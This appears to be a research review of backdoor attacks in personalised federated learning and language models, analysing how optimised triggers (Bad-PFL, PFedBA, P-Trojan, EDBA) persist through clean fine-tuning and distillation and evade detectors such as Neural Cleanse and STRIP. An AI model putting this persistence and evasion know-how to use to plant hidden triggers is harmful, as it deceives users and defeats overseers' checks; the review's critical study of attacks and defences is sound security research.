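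The test is also easier for the backdoor to survive because clients fine-tuned on the same local data they had used in federated training, for which the server had already picked each of them about a hundred times. Artificial backdoors fade more slowly when a model is fine-tuned on images it has already trained on, and Fan and colleagues didn't test Bad-PFL with fine-tuning on new images. A better test would fine-tune on new images for thousands of steps and report the ASR throughout.

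### Whether the trigger contains class features

Everything so far assumes that $\delta$ contains features of the target class and isn't just noise that happens to fool the model. As evidence, Fan and colleagues plotted the model's internal representations and found that $\delta$ lies among the pictures of aeroplanes, the target class in that example. This isn't surprising, because they had trained the generator to produce noise that the model labels as the target.

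Their second piece of evidence comes from CIFAR-10 models that they trained from scratch, with noise added only to the target class's training pictures, and then tested on clean pictures.

| Noise on the target class's training pictures | Accuracy on the target class | Accuracy on all classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3% | 80.7% |
| $\xi$ | 6.7% | 70.7% |
| $\xi$ and $\delta$ | 39.1% | 72.9% |

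The researchers interpret this to mean that $\xi$ destroys the target class's features, so the model can't learn them, and that $\delta$ puts some of them back. If $\delta$ were meaningless noise, adding it to already noisy pictures should not have helped the model recognise clean ones.

However, the two layers of noise may partly cancel out. In this experiment, $\xi$ pushes a target-class picture away from its correct label, which is the target label, while the generator produces $\delta$ to push pictures towards that label. Fan and colleagues compared the signs of $\xi$ and $\delta$ on 1,000 pictures and found that they agreed on only 26% of pixels, when chance would give about half.

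Because $\xi$ uses only the sign of the gradient, it has full strength at practically every pixel. If $\delta$ does too, and all pixels matter equally, then $\delta$ doubles $\xi$ on 26% of the pixels and cancels it on 74%, which leaves roughly half of the original push. The true figure could differ a good deal, because $\delta$ may be weaker than $\xi$ in many places and the 1,000 pictures weren't necessarily from the target class, where the two should oppose each other more.

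So the rebound to 39.1% could come from weaker noise instead of restored features. The two explanations overlap, since noise that pushes the model towards "aeroplane" must contain something the model treats as evidence of aeroplanes. They can still be told apart, because if cancellation is responsible, halving $\xi$ and leaving out $\delta$ should bring back about as much accuracy. Fan and colleagues don't report such a control.

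The low 6.7% figure is also open to question. Only the target-class pictures had noise on them, so the model may have learned to identify the class by the noise itself. It would then fail on clean test pictures even if the class's features had been perfectly visible during training. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that $\delta$ carries class features. The success of new classifiers trained on clean data is better evidence, because those classifiers had never seen the trigger.

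### The same result without poisoning

Fan and colleagues write that a model trained on natural data inevitably embeds the backdoor associated with their trigger. If that is right, the trigger should also work on an unpoisoned model, and poisoning would contribute little to the attack. Their method, Bad-PFL, would then be a way of making adversarial perturbations, and its persistence would mean only that clean fine-tuning doesn't remove a weakness that models trained on natural data already have.

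The way the trigger is built makes this objection hard to dismiss. $\xi$ is a standard one-step adversarial perturbation, and the search for $\delta$ closely resembles the trigger inversion that Chen and colleagues use to find natural backdoors. Unlike someone sticking a Post-it on a stop sign, the attacker also needs a copy of the model and the picture's correct label at the time of the attack to compute $\xi$ for a new picture.

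A client in federated learning can attack other clients without poisoning anything, because it already has a copy of the shared model. Kim and Madaan (2022), in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, describe clients that behave honestly enough in training but use their knowledge of the shared model to craft inputs that deceive other clients, for example to get past a spam filter. Training the models to resist such inputs helped only a little by itself, but combining it with personalised federated learning increased relative robustness by 60%. *Towards Robust Personalized Federated Learning* reports that common personalised methods are more vulnerable than centralised training to adversarial examples that transfer between models. Both findings can be true because they use different baselines.

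Testing Bad-PFL's trigger on a never-poisoned model would show how much of the attack's success is due to poisoning. Fan and colleagues used their unattacked models only to check two attacks with artificial triggers. They varied the poisoning rate $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.5 but did not test zero.

Their other results don't settle how much the trigger depends on poisoning. The ASR tended to rise with the poisoning rate, so poisoning probably contributes something. But the ASR still reached up to 94% with only one compromised client out of 100. That client supplies about 1% of all updates, and a fifth of its loss comes from triggered pictures, so triggered pictures made up about 0.2% of the total training weight. Either this tiny amount of poison was enough to create the backdoor, which does happen, or the trigger hardly needs poisoning to work.

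Results from other models don't narrow down the control's ASR much, and anything from about 10% to well over 90% would be believable. The optimised triggers of Dao and colleagues and of Tao and colleagues worked on unpoisoned models to very different degrees, and both were found with searches that differ from Bad-PFL's.

The researchers could easily run this experiment by training the global model with honest clients only, fitting the generator to it, and testing the trigger on the personal models before and after fine-tuning. If this control had an ASR of 70% under FedBN, poisoning would account for only 12 of Bad-PFL's 82 percentage points, and the other 70 would be due to a natural backdoor. The question for persistence would then be whether those 12 points survive clean training.

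Whether a model mislabels pictures because of poisoning or because of natural features of the target class matters for defence. A server that caught every poisoned update would remove only the errors that poisoning had added.

### Circuits shared with normal behaviour

A backdoor can benefit from clean training even if only part of it is natural. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examines language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. A sequence of three Latin words makes the models switch from English to French or German.

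The researchers tested which attention heads produce the switch in language. Attention heads carry information from one part of a text to another. The researchers gave a model an English text with a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output on texts with the real trigger, and measured how much more likely a French or German continuation became. They then looked for the heads that set the output language in normal use by comparing English texts with texts in other languages, all without triggers.

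The two searches shared three to six of their ten most important heads, depending on the model and language. This is a Jaccard index of 0.18 to 0.43, compared with less than 0.01 by chance. Switching off the shared heads made the models worse at German both with and without the trigger. For French, it had no significant effect in the two larger models, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of French in the training data.

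The Latin sequence is an artificial trigger, not a target-class trigger. But the second half of the backdoor runs through heads that the model needs for ordinary French or German, and clean training on those languages would presumably keep them working. The first half recognises the Latin words in the early layers, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the model, and ordinary text doesn't exercise that part. A target-class trigger would use normal features in both halves. Lasnier and colleagues didn't fine-tune the models, so it is still unknown whether shared heads make a backdoor last longer.

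### Survival through distillation

Distillation trains a new model, the student, to imitate an existing one, the teacher. Someone who doesn't trust the teacher's training data can train the student on trusted pictures, hoping that any backdoor won't carry over. This usually works with an artificial trigger, because the trusted pictures don't contain the trigger and so the teacher behaves normally on them.

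In *INK*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2023) used high image variance, which roughly means strong contrast, as a trigger. In the simpler version of the attack, they gave the target label to the 1% of training pictures with the highest variance. An attacker then triggers the backdoor by increasing a picture's contrast. Some trusted pictures naturally have high contrast, and the teacher mislabels those, so it poisons the student's data without the attacker's help.

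On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate (ASR) was 99.7% in the teacher and between 99.0% and 99.8% in the students, even when the students had a different architecture or were trained on a different image dataset. A second version of the attack, with correct labels on all the attacker's data, kept an ASR of 94% to 99%. Four other attacks with nearly invisible triggers fell from between 79% and 99% in the teacher to 3.5% or less in the students.

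High contrast looks natural, but poisoning created its link to the target label, as it did for sunglasses and jeans. It survives distillation because the teacher gives the student wrong labels. In clean fine-tuning, correctly labelled high-contrast pictures would train the model against the backdoor, like the object in the toy model. A feature of the target class, such as antlers for deer, keeps its link even when all the labels are right. Such a trigger should survive distillation easily, since a teacher that labels deer correctly passes on the link to antlers, but none of these experiments includes one.

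Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report something similar for language models in *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers, and at each point the teacher gives it a probability for each possible next word. The triggers were uncommon but ordinary words that fit naturally into a request. These triggers are also natural only in appearance, because the attacker planted in the teacher the link between them and the desired output, such as a harmful answer.

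When 2% of the student's training requests contained the trigger, the student's attack success rate (ASR) reached 89% in one setting. With 0.5%, it ranged from 32% to 72% across four pairs of models. Removing the student's harmful answers from training didn't stop the transfer. Removing the difference between the teacher's probabilities for triggered and ordinary requests nearly stopped it, which shows that the backdoor transferred through those probabilities. Older methods, in which the student learns from a fixed set of answers, gave ASRs of 53% to 62%.

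Fu and colleagues then tried clean fine-tuning as a defence, and the attack success rate fell from 89% to 55%. The student also produced the attacker's output on 32% of requests without the trigger, up from 16%, so the gap between the two rates shrank from 73 points to 23. The planted word had passed from teacher to student almost intact, but fine-tuning on clean answers removed most of its specific effect.

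## How trigger and model reinforce each other

Clean data can preserve the link between antlers and "deer", but an attacker can also strengthen it. In Bad-PFL, Fan and colleagues alternate between fitting the trigger to the model and training the model to respond to the trigger. They call this mutual reinforcement and say it makes the backdoor more durable.

### Two objectives, solved in turn

When the server picks a compromised client, the client first adjusts the generator, the small network that computes the target-class part of the trigger. It holds the model's parameters $\theta_g$ fixed and solves

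$$\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(F(T_w(x);\theta_g),\,y_t)\big]$$

where $w$ are the generator's parameters and $T_w(x)$ is the picture with the trigger that results from them. The client then holds $w$ fixed and trains the model on the usual poisoning objective, with $T_w$ as the trigger. The loss on triggered pictures appears in both objectives, and both steps try to reduce it. The generator gets 30 training steps each time and the model gets 15. Afterwards the client returns the generator to the attacker, who passes it to the next compromised client, so all ten work on the same one.

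Fitting the trigger first makes the second step easier, as a very simple model shows. Suppose the model multiplies each of 100 pixels by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1 and adds the results. A picture of a truck scores −2, which gives the target label "deer" a probability of 12%. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.1. The best trigger raises the pixels with positive weights and lowers the others, which adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the score, while an arbitrary pattern adds roughly nothing. The best trigger therefore raises the probability of "deer" to 27% before any poisoning.

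Training the model to answer "deer" moves each weight $w_i$ in the direction of the trigger at that pixel, $t_i$:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i+\eta\,(1-p)\,t_i$$

Here $p$ is the current probability of "deer" and $\eta$ is the learning rate. With $\eta=1$, and ignoring the rest of the image, two steps with the fitted trigger raise the probability from 27% to 43% and then 57%. With the arbitrary pattern, the probability rises from 12% to 25% and then 41%. The fitted trigger is about one step ahead, so the model needs to change less to reach the same probability.

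Refitting the trigger does not help in this example, because every weight has moved further in the direction it already had. It helps when something else changes the weights, as honest clients' training does between attacks. If that training reversed the signs of ten of the 100 weights without changing their sizes, the old trigger would lose a fifth of its effect, and refitting would restore it. Mutual reinforcement therefore gives the attacker an early advantage and a way to adapt the trigger as the model changes. In a deep network, training may also make new and better triggers possible.

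### Carrying over to personal models

The attacker fits the trigger to the global model but wants it to work on personal models. Fan and colleagues argue that the trigger carries over because the global and personal models learn similar features, either because they share layers or because a penalty keeps them close. The compromised clients also train the global model to rely more on the trigger's features, and the personal models inherit some of that reliance.

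The fitted trigger's head start also helps after clean training. If clean training undid all of the poisoning in the simple model, the fitted trigger would still give "deer" a probability of 27%, compared with 12% for the arbitrary pattern.

But mutual reinforcement could also make the trigger less natural. Once the model has learned to label the generator's output "deer", the output doesn't have to resemble a deer as much to get that label. The generator and model could then settle on an arbitrary pattern that clean data doesn't support. Fan and colleagues show one example in which the combined noise mostly changes pixels in the upper right corner. One wouldn't expect this from the features of an object, but a single image is weak evidence.

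The high attack success rate (ASR) after clients retrained their classifiers doesn't rule this out. Those classifiers were never trained on the trigger, but the shared encoder was, and the attack on FedPer showed that a poisoned encoder can represent even an artificial trigger as the target class.

### The two parts of the trigger

Bad-PFL's trigger needs both $\delta$, which raises the target label's score, and $\xi$, which lowers the correct label's score. Suppose a model scores a picture of a truck 5 for "truck" and 1 for "deer", the target label. If $\delta$ raises "deer" to 4, the model still answers "truck". If $\xi$ also lowers "truck" to 3, the model answers "deer". With $\xi$ alone, "deer" would stay at 1, so the model would answer "truck" or some third label.

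Fan and colleagues tested each part separately on CIFAR-10.

| Trigger | ASR under FedBN | ASR under FedRep |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 82.2% | 98.0% |
| Target-class features only ($\delta$) | 68.6% | 79.3% |
| Weakening noise only ($\xi$) | 13.7% | 12.8% |

Under FedRep, $\xi$ alone barely exceeds the 10% floor, but it adds almost 19 points when combined with $\delta$. This fits the description of $\xi$ as noise that lowers the model's confidence in the correct label without raising its confidence in any particular wrong one.

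The strength of $\delta$ also matters more than that of $\xi$. Reducing the limit on $\delta$ from four brightness levels to one lowered the ASR to 23% under FedBN and 55% under FedRep, while the same reduction in $\xi$ left it at 73% and 85%. A limit of two levels on $\delta$ gave about 79% under both methods, so the first two levels produce most of its effect.

Clean accuracy differs slightly between the three versions, which suggests that the researchers trained new models for each one instead of removing part of the trigger only at test time. If so, the last row shows that poisoning isn't enough, because the backdoor failed to reach the personal models even though the attacker trained the model to give the target label to pictures with $\xi$ and recomputed $\xi$ from the current model each time.

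### What alternation contributes

This ablation removes parts of the trigger but doesn't test the effect of alternating between refitting the generator and retraining the model, because the attacker still does both in turn when the trigger uses only $\delta$.

A direct test would compare three attackers. The first would refit the generator as the model changed but never train the model on triggered pictures, which amounts to the never-poisoned control missing from the evaluation of Bad-PFL. The second would fit the generator once and use that fixed version for all its poisoning. The third would alternate between refitting the generator and poisoning the model, as usual. The difference between the second and third would measure what refitting adds. Fan and colleagues don't report this comparison.

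Bad-PFL reached an ASR of up to 94% with a single compromised client, which is indirect evidence that the attack doesn't need frequent refitting. That client can refit the generator in only about 100 of the 1,000 rounds, whereas with ten compromised clients at least one takes part in about 670. But with 200 clients under FedRep, cutting the number of compromised ones from 20 to ten lowered the ASR from 98.5% to 85.9%, which suggests that frequent refitting helps. Neither experiment separates the effect of refitting from that of poisoning, because having fewer compromised clients reduces both.

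### Aligning gradients in PFedBA

*Lurking in the shadows* also alternates between trigger and model, but tries to make clean training help a backdoor whose trigger need not look like the target class. Let $L_c$ be the clean loss and $L_b$ the loss on triggered pictures with the target label. A small step of clean training changes the backdoor loss by approximately

$$L_b(\theta-\eta\nabla L_c)-L_b(\theta)\;\approx\;-\eta\,\nabla L_b\cdot\nabla L_c$$

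If the two gradients point in similar directions, the clean step also reduces the backdoor loss and so strengthens the backdoor. If they are at right angles, the step has no effect on the backdoor, and if they point in opposite directions, it weakens the backdoor.

The attack, PFedBA, uses an 8 × 8 block of pixels in the middle of a CIFAR-10 picture, about a sixteenth of the area. In its first round, the attacker chooses the pixels to reduce the backdoor loss on the still unpoisoned model. It then adjusts them, in that round and every later one, to minimise the distance between the two gradients:

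$$\min_{T}\sum_{x}\big\lVert \nabla_\theta L(F(T(x);\theta),y_t)-\nabla_\theta L(F(x;\theta),y)\big\rVert$$

After each adjustment, the compromised clients train the model on pictures with the new block.

In one experiment, each client fine-tuned the global model for five epochs on its own clean pictures. PFedBA's ASR on the resulting personal models averaged 98.7%, compared with 44% to 64% for five other attacks. Under FedRep, it reached 99.4%. Five epochs is more clean training than the three passes in Bad-PFL's longest fine-tuning test, so a backdoor can last without relying on target-class features. However, when Fan and colleagues tested PFedBA under FedRep, its ASR was 42% after clients had retrained their classifiers, compared with 89% for Bad-PFL.

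The block looks artificial, but it may exploit links in clean data. In their survey, Tao and colleagues fitted small patches to unpoisoned CIFAR-10 models and got an average ASR of 88%. The ASR of PFedBA's unattacked models was only about 7%. That would rule out this explanation if the researchers measured it with the optimised block, but not if they used the search's starting pattern.

Gradient alignment may also differ little from minimising the backdoor loss directly. Near the end of training, the clean gradient is small, so the attacker can match it by choosing a trigger whose gradient is small too. A trigger's gradient is small when the model already gives triggered pictures the target label with high confidence, which is also when the backdoor loss is low.

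The paper's ablation suggests that both objectives matter, at least when the server has defences. On the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST, PFedBA's attack success rate under FedRep was over 87% with two defences, but below 27% without gradient alignment. In another setting, leaving out the initial loss fitting reduced the success rate from over 89% to under 11%.

The drop in the first of these comparisons may come from losing alternation as well as gradient alignment. PFedBA fits the loss only in the first round, so an attacker who followed the procedure but skipped gradient alignment would never refit the trigger.

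### Aligning internal features in SPA

*SPA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) aligns the model's internal representations instead of its gradients. Ordinary poisoning tends to make the model represent triggered pictures as a separate cluster, which can reveal the attack. SPA's attacker trains the model to represent a triggered picture much like real pictures of the target class, so the later layers give it the same label. *You Can Backdoor Personalized Federated Learning* used the same idea to get past private classifiers.

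SPA adds a search for a trigger that, as in Bad-PFL, gives training a head start. Pictures with a fixed pattern are hard to move into the target class's region of the representation, so the attacker uses the current global model to find noise that already pushes pictures towards the edge of that region. Training the model then moves them further in.

Zhu and colleagues assume a single malicious client that takes part in a limited number of rounds. They report that the backdoor still worked 1,000 rounds after the client left, whereas conventional backdoors usually faded within 100 to 200 rounds. This is a longer test than Bad-PFL's 45 steps of fine-tuning, but it measures survival in the shared model, where honest clients' updates are averaged, rather than in personal models.

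SPA's noise may well count as a target-class trigger, since it moves pictures towards the target class before the attacker has trained the model on the noise. As with Bad-PFL, testing the trigger on a model that was never poisoned would show how much of the effect doesn't depend on poisoning.

### Gradient alignment in language models

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes P-Trojan, an attack that applies gradient alignment to language models without alternation. The attacker controls the model until its release, so nobody else changes it before then. The trigger is a string of 3 to 15 tokens at the end of a request. Before poisoning, the attacker searches for the string that maximises the cosine similarity between the clean and backdoor gradients at the model's last layer. Cosine similarity compares only the gradients'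 directions, so small gradients alone don't produce a good match. The attacker then trains the model to classify ordinary film reviews correctly and to answer "sorry, I cannot answer that" when the string is present.

The released model goes through two stages of clean fine-tuning, first on film reviews and then on mathematics and programming. The table compares P-Trojan with a string of the same length that the attacker chose solely to reduce the backdoor loss. Each cell gives the ASR at release, after the first stage and after the second.

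| Trigger fitted to | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | LLaMA3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor loss | 100% → 91% → 15% | 100% → 4% → 17% | 100% → 77% → 29% |
| Gradient alignment (P-Trojan) | 100% → 100% → 99% | 100% → 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% → 100% |

Cui and colleagues report 99% to 100% persistence, defined as the final attack success rate (ASR) divided by the original. Their comparison of two trigger strings is good evidence for gradient alignment because both strings had the same length, were fitted once, and started from an ASR of 100%. It also shows that fitting a trigger to the loss isn't enough to make the trigger last. Bad-PFL's generator also uses the loss, so Bad-PFL's persistence probably has another source, such as target-class features, although results from text may not carry over to images.

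The near-perfect figures depend partly on what data users fine-tune on. For the two larger models, the second stage included 2,000 clean film reviews, a common way to stop a model from forgetting an earlier task. Without them, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's ASR fell to 67%, and its accuracy on ordinary reviews was 81% instead of 88%. The backdoor weakened as the model got worse at the task the attacker had aligned it with, which supports the idea that the two are linked. But it also means fine-tuning on unrelated tasks can erode the backdoor.

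Cui and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. If fine-tuning changes the parameters by $\Delta\theta$, whose size is at most $\Delta$, their bound is

$$L_b(\theta+\Delta\theta)\;\le\;L_b(\theta)+\frac{\beta}{2}\Delta^2-\upsilon\,\Delta\,G\cos(\nabla L_b,\nabla L_c)$$

where $\beta$ and $\upsilon$ are constants and $G$ is an upper limit on the size of the gradients. They conclude that with perfectly aligned gradients, fine-tuning can't increase the backdoor loss. But the term with $\Delta^2$ outweighs the last one if the parameters move far enough. The derivation also uses $G$ as if the gradients were always that large. In a well-trained model they are usually much smaller, which makes the protective term smaller too.

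One of their measurements doesn't fit the theory either. An unoptimised trigger made of rare tokens had a gradient similarity of 0.20, compared with 0.60 for P-Trojan. Since 0.20 is positive, clean training should have strengthened the backdoor slightly, but its attack success rate fell from 100% to 70% on the smallest model. Gradient similarity at one moment evidently can't predict the outcome of a whole fine-tuning run.

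### Whether coupling makes a backdoor fragile

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, take what looks like the opposite view. They argue that fixed patterns and adversarial perturbations couple the backdoor too tightly to the model's main task, so honest clients' updates dilute it. Their attack, EDBA, looks for a trigger $T$ that makes the model's output on a triggered picture as different as possible from its output on the same picture without the trigger:

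$$\max_T\;\mathbb{E}\big[d\big(F(x+T;\theta),\,F(x;\theta)\big)\big]$$

The distance $d$ is based on cosine similarity. The attacker uses the target label only when training the model on triggered pictures, not in this search.

In EDBA, as in Bad-PFL, the trigger and the model reinforce each other. The search makes triggered pictures stand out, which makes it easier to train the model to give them a label of their own, and the attacker repeats the search as the model changes. Wang and colleagues call this a min-max method, although that term usually describes two steps that work against each other.

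| Attack | What the attacker fits the trigger to do | Refitted during training? | Natural-feature trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad-PFL | Produce the target label and weaken the true one | Yes | Target-class, if $\delta$ contains real class features |
| PFedBA | Match the clean gradient | Yes | No, an optimised block of pixels |
| SPA | Move pictures towards the target class inside the model | Yes | Possibly target-class |
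| P-Trojan | Point the backdoor gradient in the clean gradient's direction | No | No, an optimised string of tokens |
| EDBA | Change the model's output as much as possible | Yes | No, computed noise for pictures and rare words for text |

Coupling means different things in EDBA and SPA. EDBA separates a triggered picture from its own clean version, as Herath and colleagues' sunglasses attack did with faces. SPA brings a triggered picture closer to clean pictures of another class. An attack can do both. For example, suppose a model's scores for "truck" and "deer" are (4, 0) on a clean truck, (0, 4) on a clean deer, and (0, 4) on a truck with the trigger. The triggered truck's scores have a cosine similarity of 0 with the clean truck's and 1 with the deer's.

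Gradient alignment concerns how clean training affects the backdoor. Wang and colleagues want honest updates to leave the backdoor alone, so the product of the clean and backdoor gradients should be close to zero. PFedBA and P-Trojan are instead designed to make the product positive, so that honest updates strengthen the backdoor. Both approaches would avoid a negative product, which makes clean training erase the backdoor. Coupling the two tasks therefore harms the backdoor only if they pull the parameters in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues' objective doesn't control this, because a large difference in outputs doesn't determine the angle between the gradients.

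Their experiments don't settle the disagreement. In the main durability test, attackers took part for 400 rounds and then left. EDBA's attack success rate stayed high for more than 1,000 further rounds, while the rates for BadNets and Neurotoxin gradually declined. But BadNets and Neurotoxin use fixed patterns, so the test mainly shows the advantage of an optimised trigger over a fixed one, not of separation over alignment.

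A3FL, an attack that optimises an adversarial trigger, is a better comparison. By Wang and colleagues' argument, its trigger should be fragile. But while attackers were active, its ASR was at least 99.9% without defences and against each of six defences, matching EDBA's results. Adding EDBA's trigger search to A3FL did make the backdoor last longer after the attackers had left. This is the strongest evidence for separation, since A3FL's trigger was already optimised. None of these tests included PFedBA or Bad-PFL, and all used the shared global model. Personalisation could change the result, because a backdoor that honest updates do not overwrite in the shared layers may still fail to reach a client's private layers.

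## Why detectors miss natural triggers or raise false alarms

Because the trigger isn't known in advance, a detector checks for a side effect that backdoors usually have, such as one label that is unusually easy to make the model predict. It misses natural-feature triggers that lack the side effect and raises false alarms on unpoisoned models that have it. An attack can hide some of these side effects by making triggered pictures resemble the target class.

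### One label is unusually easy to reach

Neural Cleanse, probably the best-known detector based on trigger inversion, treats a backdoor as a shortcut. In a clean model, it should take a large change to make pictures of every other class look like "deer". If someone has planted a small trigger for "deer", a small change is enough. For each label $y_t$, Neural Cleanse searches for a mask $m$, which sets where and how strongly the picture changes, and a pattern $\Delta$ to put there:

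$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[L(F((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta;\theta),\,y_t)\big]+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

Here $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The first term favours changes that make the model assign the label to pictures. The second penalises large masks, and $\lambda$ sets the size of that penalty.

The defender then checks whether one label needs a much smaller mask than the others. If $s_t$ is the size of the mask for label $t$, its anomaly index is

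$$a_t=\frac{|s_t-\mathrm{median}(s)|}{1.4826\cdot\mathrm{MAD}}$$

where MAD is the median distance between the mask sizes and their own median. If the sizes follow a bell curve, the index roughly counts standard deviations. The customary threshold is 2, and only labels with unusually small masks count as suspicious.

Suppose the median mask covers 50 pixels, the MAD is 10, and the mask for "deer", the label with the planted trigger, covers only 12. The index for "deer" is 38 divided by 14.8, or about 2.6, so Neural Cleanse flags the model. Now suppose the other labels have natural backdoors, which lower the median to 20 pixels and the MAD to 5. The mask for "deer" still covers 12 pixels, but its index is only 1.1, so the model passes. Natural backdoors can therefore hide a planted one. In a clean model, they can also cause a false alarm if "deer" is the only label with a small, powerful feature.

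Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern, but many ordinary-object triggers are large. A hat covers far more of a picture than a Post-it does, and a sepia tint changes every pixel. Neural Cleanse also missed all the face models with tattoo triggers, so size isn't the only difficulty. The search is also poorly suited to triggers that vary from picture to picture, because it looks for a single pattern that works on all of them.

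### The trigger keeps predictions stable

STRIP tests inputs instead of models. It blends the incoming picture with $N$ random clean pictures and measures how uncertain the model is about the results, using the average entropy

$$H(x)=-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{c}p_{n,c}\log p_{n,c}$$

where $p_{n,c}$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$ for the $n$-th blend. With natural logarithms and ten classes, a model that gives one class 98% and divides the rest evenly has an entropy of 0.14. If it gives three classes 60%, 30% and 10%, the entropy is 0.90.

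STRIP blends each input with other images and rejects it if the model's predictions on the blends have unusually low entropy. Blending a clean stop sign with other signs should make the predictions uncertain. If the stop sign has a bright yellow square that triggers the backdoor, the square remains visible in the blends and the model still predicts "speed limit" with confidence. The defender usually sets the entropy threshold so that STRIP rejects only a small, fixed share of clean inputs.

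STRIP blends a picture with others, and it catches a trigger if the trigger survives blending and outweighs everything else in the picture. The study of physical objects showed that sunglasses often don't, so STRIP can miss them. Faint noise should also escape detection, since blending weakens it further. Target-class features must also compete with the real features of the pictures STRIP adds. A clean picture can raise a false alarm if its own features are strong enough to dominate most blends.

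### Bad-PFL under both tests

Fan and colleagues applied both detectors to ten honest clients' CIFAR-10 models, trained under FedRep, and compared Bad-PFL with three attacks that use artificial triggers. One of these, LF-Attack, plants its backdoor in the layers most important for making it work.

| Attack | STRIP entropy of triggered inputs | Anomaly index of the target label |
|---|---|---|
| Bad-PFL | 0.77 | 2.2 |
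| PFedBA | 0.25 | 4.9 |
| LF-Attack | 0.12 | 5.7 |
| Neurotoxin | 0.13 | 5.8 |
| For comparison | 0.92 (clean inputs) | 1.9 (other labels) |

Bad-PFL is the hardest to detect, but its index of 2.2 is still above the customary threshold of 2, so a defender applying the usual rule would flag the target label if its mask was smaller than the median. With only ten models and no individual results, we can't tell how many would have gone undetected.

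The mean index of 1.9 for the other labels is oddly high. By the standard formula, half of a model's labels have an index of at most about 0.67, so the rest would have to average around 3. Either several non-target labels were also outliers or Fan and colleagues calculated the index differently. The threshold of 2 may therefore mean little here, and the more useful result is that the target label barely stands out from the others.

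The results for the artificial triggers are also hard to explain. Neurotoxin and LF-Attack seldom worked under FedRep, where LF-Attack's attack success rate was 12.8%. Triggers that seldom work shouldn't keep predictions so stable or make the target label so easy to reach. Fan and colleagues may have run STRIP only on inputs where the trigger succeeded, but they don't say so.

Under STRIP, the average entropy of Bad-PFL's triggered inputs is much closer to that of clean inputs than to that of the other attacks. How many triggered inputs STRIP would catch depends on how much the entropies of clean and triggered inputs overlap, and averages don't measure that overlap.

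The test also doesn't establish that Bad-PFL evades detection because its features are natural. Its noise is faint and differs for every picture, which should be enough to cause trouble for both methods. Fan and colleagues say that a fixed $\delta$ could make the attack easier to detect. Testing a fixed $\delta$ would help separate the two explanations, and so would running Neural Cleanse on a control model that was never poisoned.

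### The trigger works on any picture

Neural Cleanse and STRIP both assume that the trigger alone activates the backdoor. *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) describes a backdoor that also requires an ordinary feature unrelated to the model's task. In one example, a face recognition model identifies anyone who smiles while wearing sunglasses as the administrator. In another, a person detector misses anyone wearing a particular blue T-shirt, but only when it rains.

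In most attacks, any picture from the affected classes activates the backdoor once it has the trigger, but with a natural trigger only some pictures from each class do. This weakens trigger inversion, which looks for a label that is unusually easy to reach. If 30% of the defender's test faces are smiling, the real trigger sends only about 30% of them to the target label, and the search must find a larger change to move the rest. STRIP, which blends each input with several others, may also fail because blending could hide the smile and switch the backdoor off.

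Ma and colleagues tested the attack against 11 defences, including Neural Cleanse and STRIP, and report that none was robust. They deliberately used a trigger that existing defences normally find easily, a plain white square in a fixed position. The failures must therefore be due to the extra condition rather than the trigger's appearance, so a natural feature can help a backdoor avoid detection even when the trigger itself is artificial.

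A defender could run the search separately on smiling faces, but would first have to guess that smiling matters. Testing many such groups would take longer and give natural backdoors more chances to cause false alarms.

### Planted triggers are foreign to the target class

A detector that searches more widely can catch more unusual triggers, but it will also find more natural backdoors. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that up to 40% of the 552 clean models in the second round of the TrojAI competition had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones.

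The models classified invented traffic signs placed on street scenes, and some of the signs looked very similar. In one clean model, two classes were both blue octagons that differed only in a small central symbol. ABS, a scanner that examines internal neurons to guess likely target labels and then searches for a trigger, found a patch resembling one of the symbols and reported the model as backdoored. The same problem can occur with real photographs. In a clean ImageNet model, a 25 × 25 pixel patch with junco features such as the eyes and beak made the model label 78% of hummingbirds as juncos.

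A stricter size limit would avoid some of these errors but miss large triggers. The planted polygons in that round covered 85 to 3,200 pixels. When Liu and colleagues let ABS search for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, it flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models.

EX-RAY takes a trigger that another scanner has found and classifies it as natural or planted. It assumes that a natural trigger consists of the features that already distinguish the target class from the victim class, whose pictures the trigger changes. A planted trigger should consist of other features.

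The first step finds the features that distinguish the two classes. EX-RAY splits the model at a late layer, so that $g$ turns a picture into a list of features and $h$ turns the list into a label. For a victim picture $x_v$ and a target picture $x_t$, it looks for the smallest mask $M$ that satisfies

$$h\big((1-M)\odot g(x_v)+M\odot g(x_t)\big)=\text{target},$$

$$h\big((1-M)\odot g(x_t)+M\odot g(x_v)\big)=\text{victim}$$

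The two pictures exchange a feature where $M$ is 1, keep their own where it is 0, and mix the two for values in between. The exchange must reverse both labels. In practice, EX-RAY fits one mask, $M_1$, to random pairs that together cover all the available pictures.

The second step repeats the search with victim pictures and copies of the same pictures with the trigger added. The resulting mask, $M_2$, shows which features the trigger changes. EX-RAY then classifies the trigger as natural if the masks overlap enough:

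$$\sum\min(M_1,M_2)\;>\;\beta\,\min\Big(\sum M_1,\sum M_2\Big)$$

where $\beta$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. For example, suppose the model has five features and $M_1$ is (0, 0, 1, 0, 1). A trigger with $M_2$ = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0.8) overlaps by 1.8 out of a possible 1.8, so it counts as natural. If $M_2$ were (1, 0, 0.2, 1, 0), the overlap would be only 0.2 out of 2, and the trigger would probably count as planted.

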